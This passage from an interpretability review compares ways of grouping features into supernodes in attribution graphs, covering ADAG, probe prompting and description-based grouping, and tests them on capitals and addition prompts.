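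| | "40" feature | "50" feature | Total activity | Count | Room left | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 42 | 8 | the word |
| Second line | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 48 | 2 | a line break |

A supernode called "character count" has the same total activity in both rows, although the model should behave differently in each. Adding up the features' activity loses the information that distinguishes the two cases, which is how the activity is divided among the features.

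This also affects steering. Doubling the activity of the whole group leaves the balance within it unchanged, so the count should stay about the same. Gurnee and colleagues treat the overall strength of the signal as a measure of the model's confidence in its count. A researcher who doubled the group's activity and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the count. Gurnee and colleagues instead took a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line and replaced the model's representation of that number with its average representation of other numbers. The model's line-breaking behaviour changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

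A group of tiles can still be useful in a graph for one prompt if its label includes the value, such as "about 42 characters into the line". That label is correct for this prompt, but the same group would need a different label for another prompt.

It's easy to mistake tiles for duplicates. Before running controlled tests, Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences weren't obvious from the example texts. Grouping features by descriptions of such texts would probably merge them. A better check is to vary the quantity while keeping the rest of the prompt similar. Duplicates should become more and less active together, whereas one tile should fade as the next becomes active.

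The line-counting features are also a partial exception to what Leask and colleagues found. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that this is because the start of the line is a fixed point shared by every dictionary. But they did see some splitting. Three features cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at any line width, one responds more strongly on long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line. Merging these three would keep the character count but lose some information about the line width.

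Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar tiling where the model can compute the quantity from the token itself. Where it has to combine information from several positions or extract meaning from the text, the representation had more dimensions or no clear structure. A researcher therefore can't assume that every set of features that represents a quantity lies along a line.

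Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing one curve as many separate features. Describing the curve directly is simpler, but it takes a lot of a researcher's time and works best when the researcher already knows which quantity to look for. Gurnee's team needed the features to identify that quantity. Their earlier attempt to study line breaking without features had gone badly, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

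### Would better nodes remove the need to group?

Much of this clutter comes from the way researchers build dictionaries, so a different choice of nodes might remove it.

Cross-layer transcoders deal with repetition across layers, which also makes graphs easier to follow back to the prompt. In a per-layer graph, pruning can remove one link from a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the researcher then can't trace the path any further. But cross-layer transcoders don't prevent splitting. The three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues had to merge came from one. Researchers have good reasons to keep enlarging these transcoders, because larger versions reconstruct the model's activity better and have more interpretable features, but this presumably produces more splitting. Larger versions also showed signs of predicting the effects of interventions slightly less well.

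Nested dictionaries, which researchers call Matryoshka dictionaries after the Russian dolls, are aimed at splitting and absorption. The training procedure requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole:

loss = Σₖ ‖x − x̂ₖ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x is the activity and x̂ₖ is its reconstruction from only the first nₖ features. The sizes nₖ might be 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first thousand features must reconstruct the activity without the narrower ones that come later, so they should represent general concepts. This should discourage absorption, because if a general "Texas" feature among the first thousand didn't activate on "Dallas", the smallest reconstruction would be less accurate, with no specific "Dallas" feature to supply the missing information.

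The order of the features gives the researcher a rough hierarchy, and using only the earlier features would give a coarser description. But someone still has to pick the sizes, and general and specific features can be active together, so a graph might still need grouping. Nesting doesn't prevent repetition across layers, and representing a quantity would still take several features. The extra requirements also can't improve the best reconstruction that a full dictionary of the same size could achieve, and may make it worse.

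Using raw neurons would avoid the need to choose a dictionary size. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025, setting weakly active neurons to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues got a more favourable result for neurons in 2026 by using neuron activations as nodes instead of the outputs of the whole MLP.

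Cammarata makes the strongest case that single neurons have clear meanings. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% or so had two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

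Even if this is right, an explanation made of clear neurons may still be long. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had many neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it happens in the model itself, so a dictionary can't be the cause. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them but would still need to group them.

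Larger models may need more grouping. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons that must stay active rose about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues reported that neurons are sparse, which may well be true as a share of the model, but the number of nodes matters more to someone reading a graph.

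Patel and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They built graphs of Gemma-2-2B for 100 prompts about capitals, once with raw neurons and once with transcoder features. They then annotated both sets with the same automatic pipeline, in which a language model sorts described nodes into groups.

| Average per graph | Raw neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes after pruning | 148.1 | 44.6 |
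| Nodes placed in supernodes | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in supernodes | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Different graph sizes probably explain some of the difference in shares, but not most of it. Patel and colleagues kept about 150 neurons per graph so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar. A larger graph includes weaker nodes, which are less likely to fit into any group. On 15 other prompts, the pipeline grouped 54% of the top 50 transcoder features and 45% of the top 150. The comparison is loose because the prompts were different, but 45% is still about twice the share for neurons.

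Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons have no clean concept, which seems to conflict with Cammarata's 90%. The two audited different models, and Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than Qwen3-32B. The pipeline also leaves out nodes that it labels irrelevant to the prompt. An ungrouped neuron may therefore have a clear meaning unrelated to capitals, so the share of grouped nodes doesn't measure how clear the neurons' meanings are.

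Some of the missing groups are more serious omissions. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the pipeline found a "Vermont" supernode among the transcoder features but not among the neurons, even though Vermont is the step that connects Burlington to Montpelier. On a similar prompt about Wilmington, the neuron graph lacked the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the transcoder graph had. These are two selected examples, and the model may well represent Vermont in its neurons. If it spreads the state over many neurons with slightly different meanings, as Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest, a pipeline that processes one description at a time could easily miss it.

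## How can the grouping be automated?

A person grouping features by hand can switch between several kinds of evidence, but a program needs a fixed rule for when two features are similar. Three recent programs each use a different rule. ADAG groups features that depend on the same words of the prompt and have the same effect on the output. Probe prompting groups features that behave alike on a few related prompts. The pipeline by Patel and colleagues groups features whose written descriptions have similar meanings.

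These rules can produce different groupings. A hard case is the late-layer feature in the Dallas graph that is active just before "Austin" but makes that word less likely. A program that groups features only by when they are active would put it with the "say Austin" features.

### Grouping by causal role

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG for a set of prompts rather than a single one. Their main set consists of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their main model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The nodes in their graphs are raw neurons, but the method would also work on dictionary features.

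They think the usual evidence is too local. Example texts show where a neuron is active but not which earlier words activated it. The list of promoted tokens shows only a neuron's direct effect on the prediction at the same position. In a random sample of neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time.

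ADAG therefore gives each node two lists of numbers on each prompt. The input attribution has one number for each word of the prompt, and the output contribution has one for each of the five most likely next tokens:

Attr(m)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ  
Contrib(m)ⱼ = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the node's activity, xᵢ is the vector that represents word i at the start of the model, and yⱼ is the output logit of candidate j. ADAG computes these derivatives in a copy of the model with frozen attention patterns, much like the local replacement model. The derivatives include effects that pass through other nodes, whereas an edge covers only the direct effect of one node on another.

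To compare two nodes on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity a of their input lists and the cosine similarity c of their output lists. It sets any negative value to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas the plain average is 0.5. Two nodes therefore need to match on both sides to get a high score.

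Take three nodes on the Dallas question, with invented numbers:

| Node | From "state" | From "Dallas" | To "Austin" | To "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

All three respond mostly to "Dallas". A and B promote both answers, while C suppresses both.

| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
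| A and C | 0.99 | −0.60, set to 0 | 0 |

For A and B, the calculation is 2 × 0.99 × 0.89 / (0.99 + 0.89) ≈ 0.94. A plain average would give A and C a score of about 0.2, weakly linking two nodes with opposite effects. ADAG would treat the feature that suppresses "Austin" like C and keep it separate from the features that promote "Austin".

ADAG then averages s over all prompts on which both nodes survived pruning. If two nodes never appear together, their score is zero. A score from a single shared prompt counts as much as one from a hundred.

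The rule has trouble with consecutive steps. Suppose that a "Dallas" node affects only a "Texas" node, and that the "Texas" node gets all its input from the "Dallas" node through a positive weight w. Then

Attr(Texas) = w · Attr(Dallas)

and the output contributions of the two nodes are proportional too. Both cosine similarities are 1, so ADAG scores the two steps as identical. Adding a question about Houston wouldn't help, because the "Dallas" node would probably drop out of that graph, and ADAG skips prompts on which either node is missing. Real nodes have more inputs and outputs than this, so the match is rarely perfect. Still, one of ADAG's groups for the capitals questions has the name "Dallas Texas", whereas the researchers' own manual grouping of the same circuit had separate groups for Dallas and Texas.

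### From similarity scores to groups

The scores form a square table S, with a row and a column for each node. ADAG uses spectral clustering to divide the nodes into k groups. It first computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2)

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of S. If the nodes formed k internally connected groups with no links between groups, L would have exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and the matching eigenvectors would reveal the groups. In practice there are links between groups, so ADAG takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates. Strongly linked nodes end up close together. The program then runs k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each node to the nearest of k centres, moves the centres to the middle of their nodes, and repeats.

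Arora and colleagues chose k, the number of groups, by hand. They used 64 for the capitals questions and 20 for a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful medical advice from the model. Spectral clustering also puts every node in a group, whereas human annotators leave most nodes out. Many of the 64 groups have little to do with any one question. The graph for the Dallas question, for example, has groups named "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". To make the diagram readable, the researchers kept only the 50 strongest edges and hid any group that had none of them.

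They compared nine versions of the clustering on the capitals questions, with 16 and with 64 groups. Each cell in the table below gives the value for 16 groups and then for 64. Imbalance is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, so it is zero when all groups are the same size. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when nodes are more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last measure is the share of pairs within a group whose effects have opposite signs on every candidate output.

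| Version | Imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normalised L** | | | |
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain average, negatives set to 0 | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Plain average, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| **L without normalisation (D − S)** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
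| Plain average, negatives set to 0 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| Plain average, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| **Both lists joined into one** | | | |
| K-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward (merges the closest groups step by step) | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

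Joining the two lists and running a standard algorithm works badly, because the group sizes are very uneven and 10% to 23% of the pairs within groups have opposing effects. Normalising L does the most to even out the sizes. Once L is normalised, using the harmonic mean nearly eliminates the opposing pairs.

The version that ADAG uses is a sensible compromise. One version without normalisation has a higher silhouette score at 64 groups, but its groups are much less even in size. ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, so many nodes must lie near the border between groups. The silhouette score uses the same input and output lists that the program clustered, so it can't show whether those lists capture the right kind of similarity.

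The count of opposing pairs is also lenient. A pair that disagrees about "Austin" but agrees about any other candidate isn't counted, even if "Austin" is the answer the researcher wants to explain. As for balance, there is no reason for every concept to have the same number of neurons. The five groups people made for the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B have an imbalance of about 0.4, close to ADAG's, but that is only one graph.

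ADAG names the groups after forming them, so the names can't influence which nodes belong together. One language model reads the prompts with the most influential words marked and writes several candidate descriptions. Another predicts each word's influence from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description that yields the predictions best correlated with the real values. It does the same for the outputs, and a more capable model condenses the two descriptions into a short name. A group that suppresses something gets a name like "not[southern capitals]". The names seem less reliable than the groups. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another, presumably because the summarising model ran more than once.

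ADAG clusters a whole set of prompts at once, so each group contains the same neurons wherever it appears. Groups made by hand for each graph may not be this consistent. The method also scales well. Tracing 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four GPUs.

### Grouping by behaviour on related prompts

Probe prompting first appeared in 2025. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes the current version, built for Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. The method addresses a common ambiguity. If a feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, that prompt alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature detects the word "is" or prepares the answer that comes next.

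The program keeps the features that carry 95% of the graph's influence. A language model then picks the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probes about them in a similar sentence structure. For a prompt about Dallas, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records how active each feature is on every token of every probe and summarises this in a few numbers, which Birardi and Paulo call a cross-prompt activation signature.

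Most of the signature depends on a distinction between function words and content words. The program has a fixed list of 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of", and it treats everything else as a content word. The signature includes:

- how often the feature's peak is on its most common peak word, and how many different peak words it has
- the share of active probes on which the peak is on a function word
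- the gap between function words and content words, which is 100 × (highest activity on a function word − highest activity on a content word) / highest activity overall
- sparsity, which is (peak − mean) / peak on a typical probe, so a low value means that the activity is spread over many words

The program checks the rules below in order and applies the first one that fits.

| Order | Condition | Role |
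|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same peak word on at least 80% of probes, and no other peak word | Dictionary: detects one word |
| 2 | Gap of at least 50, at least 90% confidence that peaks are on function words, and layer 7 or later | Say X |
| 3 | Sparsity below 0.45 | Relationship: active across a whole phrase |
| 4 | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of peaks on content words, or gap below 50 | Concept: active on several related words |
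| 5 | Anything else | Set aside for review |

As an exception, the program counts a feature as a dictionary feature if it meets the fourth rule only because it is in an early layer. Birardi and Paulo based the four roles on the kinds of supernode that appeared in earlier case studies, and they regard the division as deliberately coarse.

The main example is feature 74108 in layer 20. On the Dallas prompt, it activates only weakly, at 3.6 on "is", so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. Its activation reaches 26.3 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and about 63 on "the", just before "capital", in a probe that describes a capital as a state's seat of government. The first rule doesn't apply because the feature has two different peak words. The second rule classifies it as a "say X" feature because both peak words are function words, its activation on content words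 is negligible, and layer 20 is late enough.

To find X for a "Say (X)" name, the program searches up to seven tokens from the peak for the nearest content word. It searches forward from words like "is" and "the", backward from "of" and the possessive "'s", and in both directions from conjunctions. The feature's strongest peak comes just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)". Birardi and Paulo write that all its peaks come immediately before that word, but on the Texas probe the peak comes before "Austin". The feature may therefore promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital". The human annotators' label, "capital cities / say a capital city", was similarly vague.

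The program names features from the other roles after the content word on which they are most active, such as "Texas", and gives relationship features names like "(containing) related". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program leaves out any feature whose role or name agrees on less than 60% of the probes.

On the Dallas prompt, this method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". The resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 for the human-annotated one. But the human annotators pinned far fewer features, and completeness doesn't depend on the grouping, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the groups are good.

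The probes help where ADAG has trouble. A probe that mentions Texas but not Dallas should activate a "Texas" feature but not a "Dallas" feature, and the program did separate the two. But it never checks which tokens a feature promotes. If the feature that suppresses "Austin" activates most strongly on "is" just before "Austin", the program will label it "Say (Austin)" and group it with the features that promote "Austin".

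The quality of the probes matters too. As published, the first rule doesn't require the peak to be on a content word. A late feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would count as a detector of "is", even if it was preparing the answer. The example feature avoids this only because one of its probes has "the" in the relevant place.

Grouping by exact name can also split one concept in two. In a graph about Huckleberry Finn, the program formed one supernode called "Finn", with 64 features, and another called "uckleberry", with 65. A person would probably have merged them, or at least noticed that they refer to the same character. The fixed word list also causes problems in other languages. On a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the program did not form sensible groups until Birardi and Paulo added French function words to the list.

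Processing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU, including generating the graph. The language model is used only to write the probes, and every step after that is deterministic.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would give useful annotations. They used one language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions.

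For each feature, the model reads the prompt, five texts that strongly activate the feature, and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then writes a short label and a few words of explanation. In the Dallas graph, one feature got the label "say 'governor'" because it is active on the names of states and promotes "governor". Another got "capital (economics)" because the texts that activate it are about loans and capital markets. The model is instructed to use "say" only when the evidence is consistent, and otherwise to name the concept.

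The model then groups the features in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, and can merge, rename or drop groups and move misplaced features.

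In every phase, it also sees the prompt and the original model's three most likely next tokens.

The instructions write down much of what human annotators do tacitly. Group names have at most five words and should come from the members' descriptions, not from the prompt. A group that suppresses X must stay separate from the group for X, so the model can handle the troublesome "Austin" feature correctly if the feature's description mentions the suppression. Purely grammatical patterns belong in no group, so the final phase would probably remove the human annotators' "preposition followed by place name" group.

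The rules also differ from human practice on words with several senses. Under the rules, the model should put features for an irrelevant sense in a separate group, so "capital (economics)" would go in a group named something like "capital (general)". Ameisen and colleagues would be more willing to put such a feature in the main "capital" group if it played the same role on this prompt.

Some of the instructions conflict. One is not to force a match if no group clearly fits, and another is to prefer a plausible group over leaving a borderline feature out. How borderline features are grouped therefore depends on how the model weighs the two.

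The first phase largely determines the set of groups. On 15 graphs, the pipeline made an average of 7.1 groups when it saw only the top 50 features and 8.3 when it saw the full graphs, of about 585 features each, although the number of grouped features rose from 27 to 208. The small increase in groups is partly a result of the design, because the instructions for the second phase call for few new groups, so it doesn't show that the top 50 features already contain nearly all the relevant concepts. The final review also lowers both counts. Without it, the full graphs had 11.1 groups and 250 grouped features.

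A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and a graph of about 585 features costs about $0.60. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 heavily pruned graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which at that rate would have cost around $50. Annotating them by hand would take at least 1,000 hours.

The pipeline uses few resources, but it ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and edges. It therefore can't distinguish a "Texas" feature active at "Dallas" from one active at "is", or one that acts early from one that acts late. It also can't check whether the members of a group promote one another or push later nodes in the same direction. It can separate features for reading a word from features for preparing to say it only if the word "say" is in the description.

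The model might also group features to fit a preconceived explanation. Its input includes both the prompt and the likely answer, and its training data probably includes the Dallas example, so it could produce a "Texas" group almost without using the features. The rule about taking names from the descriptions should help, but the researchers don't report a run in which the prompt and predicted answer were hidden from the model.

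### Human input and checking

| | ADAG | Probe prompting | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Effects of words on the node, and of the node on outputs | Activity on four or five probes | Example texts, and promoted and suppressed tokens |
| What people still decide | The set of prompts and the number of groups | The thresholds, roles and function words | The written instructions |
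| "Dallas" and "Texas" features | May merge | Stay separate | Stay separate |
| Feature that suppresses "Austin" | Stays apart from "say Austin" | Likely to join "Say (Austin)" | Stays apart if the description mentions the suppression |

All of these methods still rely on human judgement, but they mostly move it from the individual graph to the design of the program, where a researcher makes each choice once and other people can inspect it. Birardi and Paulo, for instance, adjusted their thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs and then fixed them for all later experiments. This makes the groups more consistent, but a bad choice affects every graph.

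Probe prompting gives the clearest explanation of why a feature is in a particular group, such as "Texas", because a researcher can look up the rule that applied, the value that met it and the word that supplied the name. Each feature's role and name depend only on its own signature, so the researcher can also correct one feature without moving any others.

With ADAG, a researcher can look up how similar two nodes are and trace the score back to particular words and outputs. But whether the two nodes share a group also depends on all the other scores and on k, so adding prompts or changing k could move a node to a different group even if the node itself hasn't changed.

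The description-based groups are the easiest to check by eye, because anyone can read the members' descriptions and decide whether they belong together. Finding out why the model grouped particular features together is harder. The model gives a rationale for each group, but that rationale may not be what determined the grouping, and a second run could produce different groups.

It isn't clear which method groups features best, because the three papers use different models or different kinds of node, and none compares all three methods on the same graphs. A combination might work better than any single method. For example, a program could group features by description and then use ADAG's output contributions to find members of the same group with opposing effects.

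Some newer tools still leave the grouping to the user. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) is a library that trains cross-layer transcoders, describes their features automatically and computes attribution graphs. In its interface, users define clusters, connect them with edges and steer each cluster as a unit.

In *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, a user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether irrelevant features drive a prediction, and a team of AI agents follows the edges of the graph to find an answer. On three tasks, including uncovering knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, the system matched or beat methods that don't use attribution graphs. The user gets an answer instead of a labelled diagram, so supernodes may matter less when software reads the graph. But anyone checking the answer would still need a readable account of the path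 the agents followed.

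## Do automatic groupings reveal the mechanism?

A label such as "Texas" can be accurate for every feature in a group without explaining how the model got to "Austin". Most tests of automatic grouping measure label accuracy, because a language model can easily score it. Only a few check the groups against a mechanism that researchers already know.

### Matching groups to their members

Patel and colleagues tested their description-based pipeline on the 15 public graphs that people had grouped by hand. The prompts include analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: US:", Michael Jordan's sport in three languages, two one-digit sums, and sentences where the model has to choose between "is" and "are".

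For every group, whether a person or the pipeline made it, GPT-5 mini describes each member and then condenses those descriptions into one for the whole group. The names that the human annotators chose play no part, so the comparison is about which features belong together. A language model then takes two tests:

- **Feature detection:** It reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions. One belongs to a member of the group, and nine belong to ungrouped features from the same graph. It has to pick the member, and guessing would succeed 10% of the time.
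- **Text detection:** It reads the group's description and ten texts. Five strongly activate members of the group, and five activate ungrouped features. It has to pick the right five, and guessing would get 50%.

The researchers ran each question with five random seeds, then averaged the results over the groups in each graph and over the 15 graphs. They also scored groups of randomly chosen features.

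| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, full graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |

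Random groups score higher than guessing (10% and 50%), probably because even a meaningless group gets a description that mentions some of its contents. They are therefore a better baseline than guessing, and both the human and the automatic groups score far above them.

The fairest comparison is with the top 50 features, where the pipeline's groups are closest in size to the human ones. The two tie on text detection, which uses the original texts, but the pipeline is 14 points ahead on feature detection. That lead is hard to interpret because feature detection uses the same kind of description that the pipeline sorted. A person may group two features because they have similar edges, even if their descriptions look unrelated. For example, the "synergy" feature in an earlier graph's group for Michael Jordan would lower the human score on feature detection, even if it belongs in that group.

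The 93.4% for full graphs may also overstate how good those groups are. In a full graph, the pipeline has sorted every feature it considers relevant, so the ungrouped features are mostly off topic and easy to rule out. When people or the pipeline group only a few dozen features, the ungrouped features probably include more "Texas" features, which could fit the group's description as well as the correct answer does.

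### When a language model writes and judges the labels

GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions, formed the automatic groups and took the tests, so the results might have been biased towards its own wording. Patel and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with two other judges, using the full-graph version of the pipeline. Each cell gives the feature detection result, then the text detection result.

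| Judge | Human groups | Pipeline groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% / 81.8% | 93.4% / 83.2% | 22.1% / 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% / 81.9% | 93.3% / 81.3% | 22.7% / 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% / 72.0% | 84.9% / 70.9% | 19.7% / 50.3% |

The pipeline still leads on feature detection with the other two judges, so its lead wasn't just GPT-5 mini recognising its own work. On text detection, both of those judges score the human groups about a point higher, which means little with 15 prompts.

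The pipeline groups features by their descriptions, and the test then rewards similar descriptions. Changing the judge doesn't remove this other source of bias. Every judge was also a language model, so it's still unknown whether a person would find the groups equally clear.

The scores also don't show which of two coherent groupings is more useful. On a prompt about the season after spring, the pipeline made a group called "say summer", while the human annotators had a broader group for seasons and times of year. On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the pipeline separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the annotators had merged into broader groups. The finer grouping seems better for explaining why the model chose a particular answer, but a judge could match members to their groups in either version.

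Arora and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that varied only the descriptions of the groups, not the groups themselves. They took eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A human expert and a language model saw the same evidence and described which words of the prompt influence each group and which outputs it promotes. Arora and colleagues scored both sets of descriptions with ADAG's usual method. Another model predicts a group's effects from its description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects, so 1 is perfect.

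| Group | Output, human | Output, machine | Input, human | Input, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.610 | 0.946 | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| Texas | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.925 | 0.871 |
| state | 0.477 | 0.810 | 0.933 | 0.981 |
| capital | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| location | 0.579 | 0.739 | 0.618 | 0.771 |
| say a location | 0.656 | 0.846 | 0.545 | 0.465 |
| say a capital | 0.518 | 0.727 | 0.853 | 0.797 |
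| say Austin | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.665 | 0.437 |
| **Mean** | **0.648** | **0.812** | **0.779** | **0.774** |

The machine's descriptions of outputs are at least as good as the human's for every group. The averages for descriptions of inputs are almost equal, but the human did better on all three "say" groups, which are closest to the answer.

The machine also had an advantage, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each kind and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. For inputs, going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially, and an expert with 20 attempts would presumably have improved too. This is still a more demanding test than matching texts, because a description has to predict measured effects. But it doesn't test whether the description explains how one group affects another.

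### Finding the intermediate step

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, for which researchers know what a good explanation should contain. Fifty have a US state as the intermediate step, and 50 have a country. For "The capital of the country containing Munich is", the pipeline should find a group for Germany. The researchers searched the group names for the right state or country and corrected errors in the matching by hand.

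The pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two others, a suitable feature was present but the pipeline left it ungrouped. The last graph had no such feature after pruning.

This is a good result, although the annotating model could have guessed the right country from the prompt alone. There is some evidence that it didn't, because when the same model annotated raw neurons for the Burlington prompt, it had the same clues but made no "Vermont" group. Suppressing the groups it found among transcoder features also made the correct answer less likely, so the groups contain features that affect the answer.

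A "Germany" group is only one part of the mechanism. In the full explanation, "Munich" activates Germany, which in turn promotes "Berlin", but the pipeline doesn't use the edges that represent these steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, the model in these tests, also uses shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin. If a shortcut were mainly responsible for the answer on some prompt, the pipeline could produce the same groups and still pass the test.

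### Addition

Addition is a harder test because its important steps, unlike states, don't have familiar names. Earlier attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route combines "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum of about 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The model combines these two results to get 95.

Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers. A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups by what they describe.

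| What the name describes | Groups | Share | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% | 368 |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% | 191 |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% | 9 |
| Something else | 103 | 5% | 81 |

At most 12 of the roughly 200 graphs had a group whose name described a mechanism. In the two graphs the researchers show, the groups have names like "digit tokens" and "year digits", and no name describes carrying, estimating the size of the sum or looking up a result.

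Yet the groups did well on the detection tests. On 20 of these graphs, they scored 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection. The text score is lower than the 82% to 84% on the earlier prompts but still well above chance. Someone who saw only the feature detection score would have thought the pipeline was working.

We can't be sure that Gemma-2-2B adds the way the pipeline was supposed to uncover, because the evidence for the two routes comes from other models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with an algorithm they call "Clock". Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B has circular representations of numbers and uses them even to work out which month comes six months after August.

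The two example graphs also explain only the first digit of the answer, which is "5" for 114 + 405 and "1" for 60 + 90. The last digit hardly matters for predicting the first, so an "ends in 5" group might not be important even if the model has such features. But the model would still need a rough estimate of the sum, and the groups don't show that either.

### Why coherent groups can miss the mechanism

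The detection tests measure whether the members of a group have something in common that other features lack. What they have in common may have little to do with how the model computes the answer. Take six invented features for 36 + 59:

| Feature | Grouped by subject | Grouped by route |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | digits | exact last digit |
| Second number ends in 9 | digits | exact last digit |
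| Sum ends in 5 | sums | exact last digit |
| First number is near 36 | amounts | rough size |
| Second number is near 60 | amounts | rough size |
| Sum is near 92 | sums | rough size |

A judge could match features to groups whether the groups are based on subject or on route, so both groupings might score well. Only the grouping by route shows that the model does two calculations in parallel. A pipeline that uses feature descriptions but not edges will tend to group by subject.

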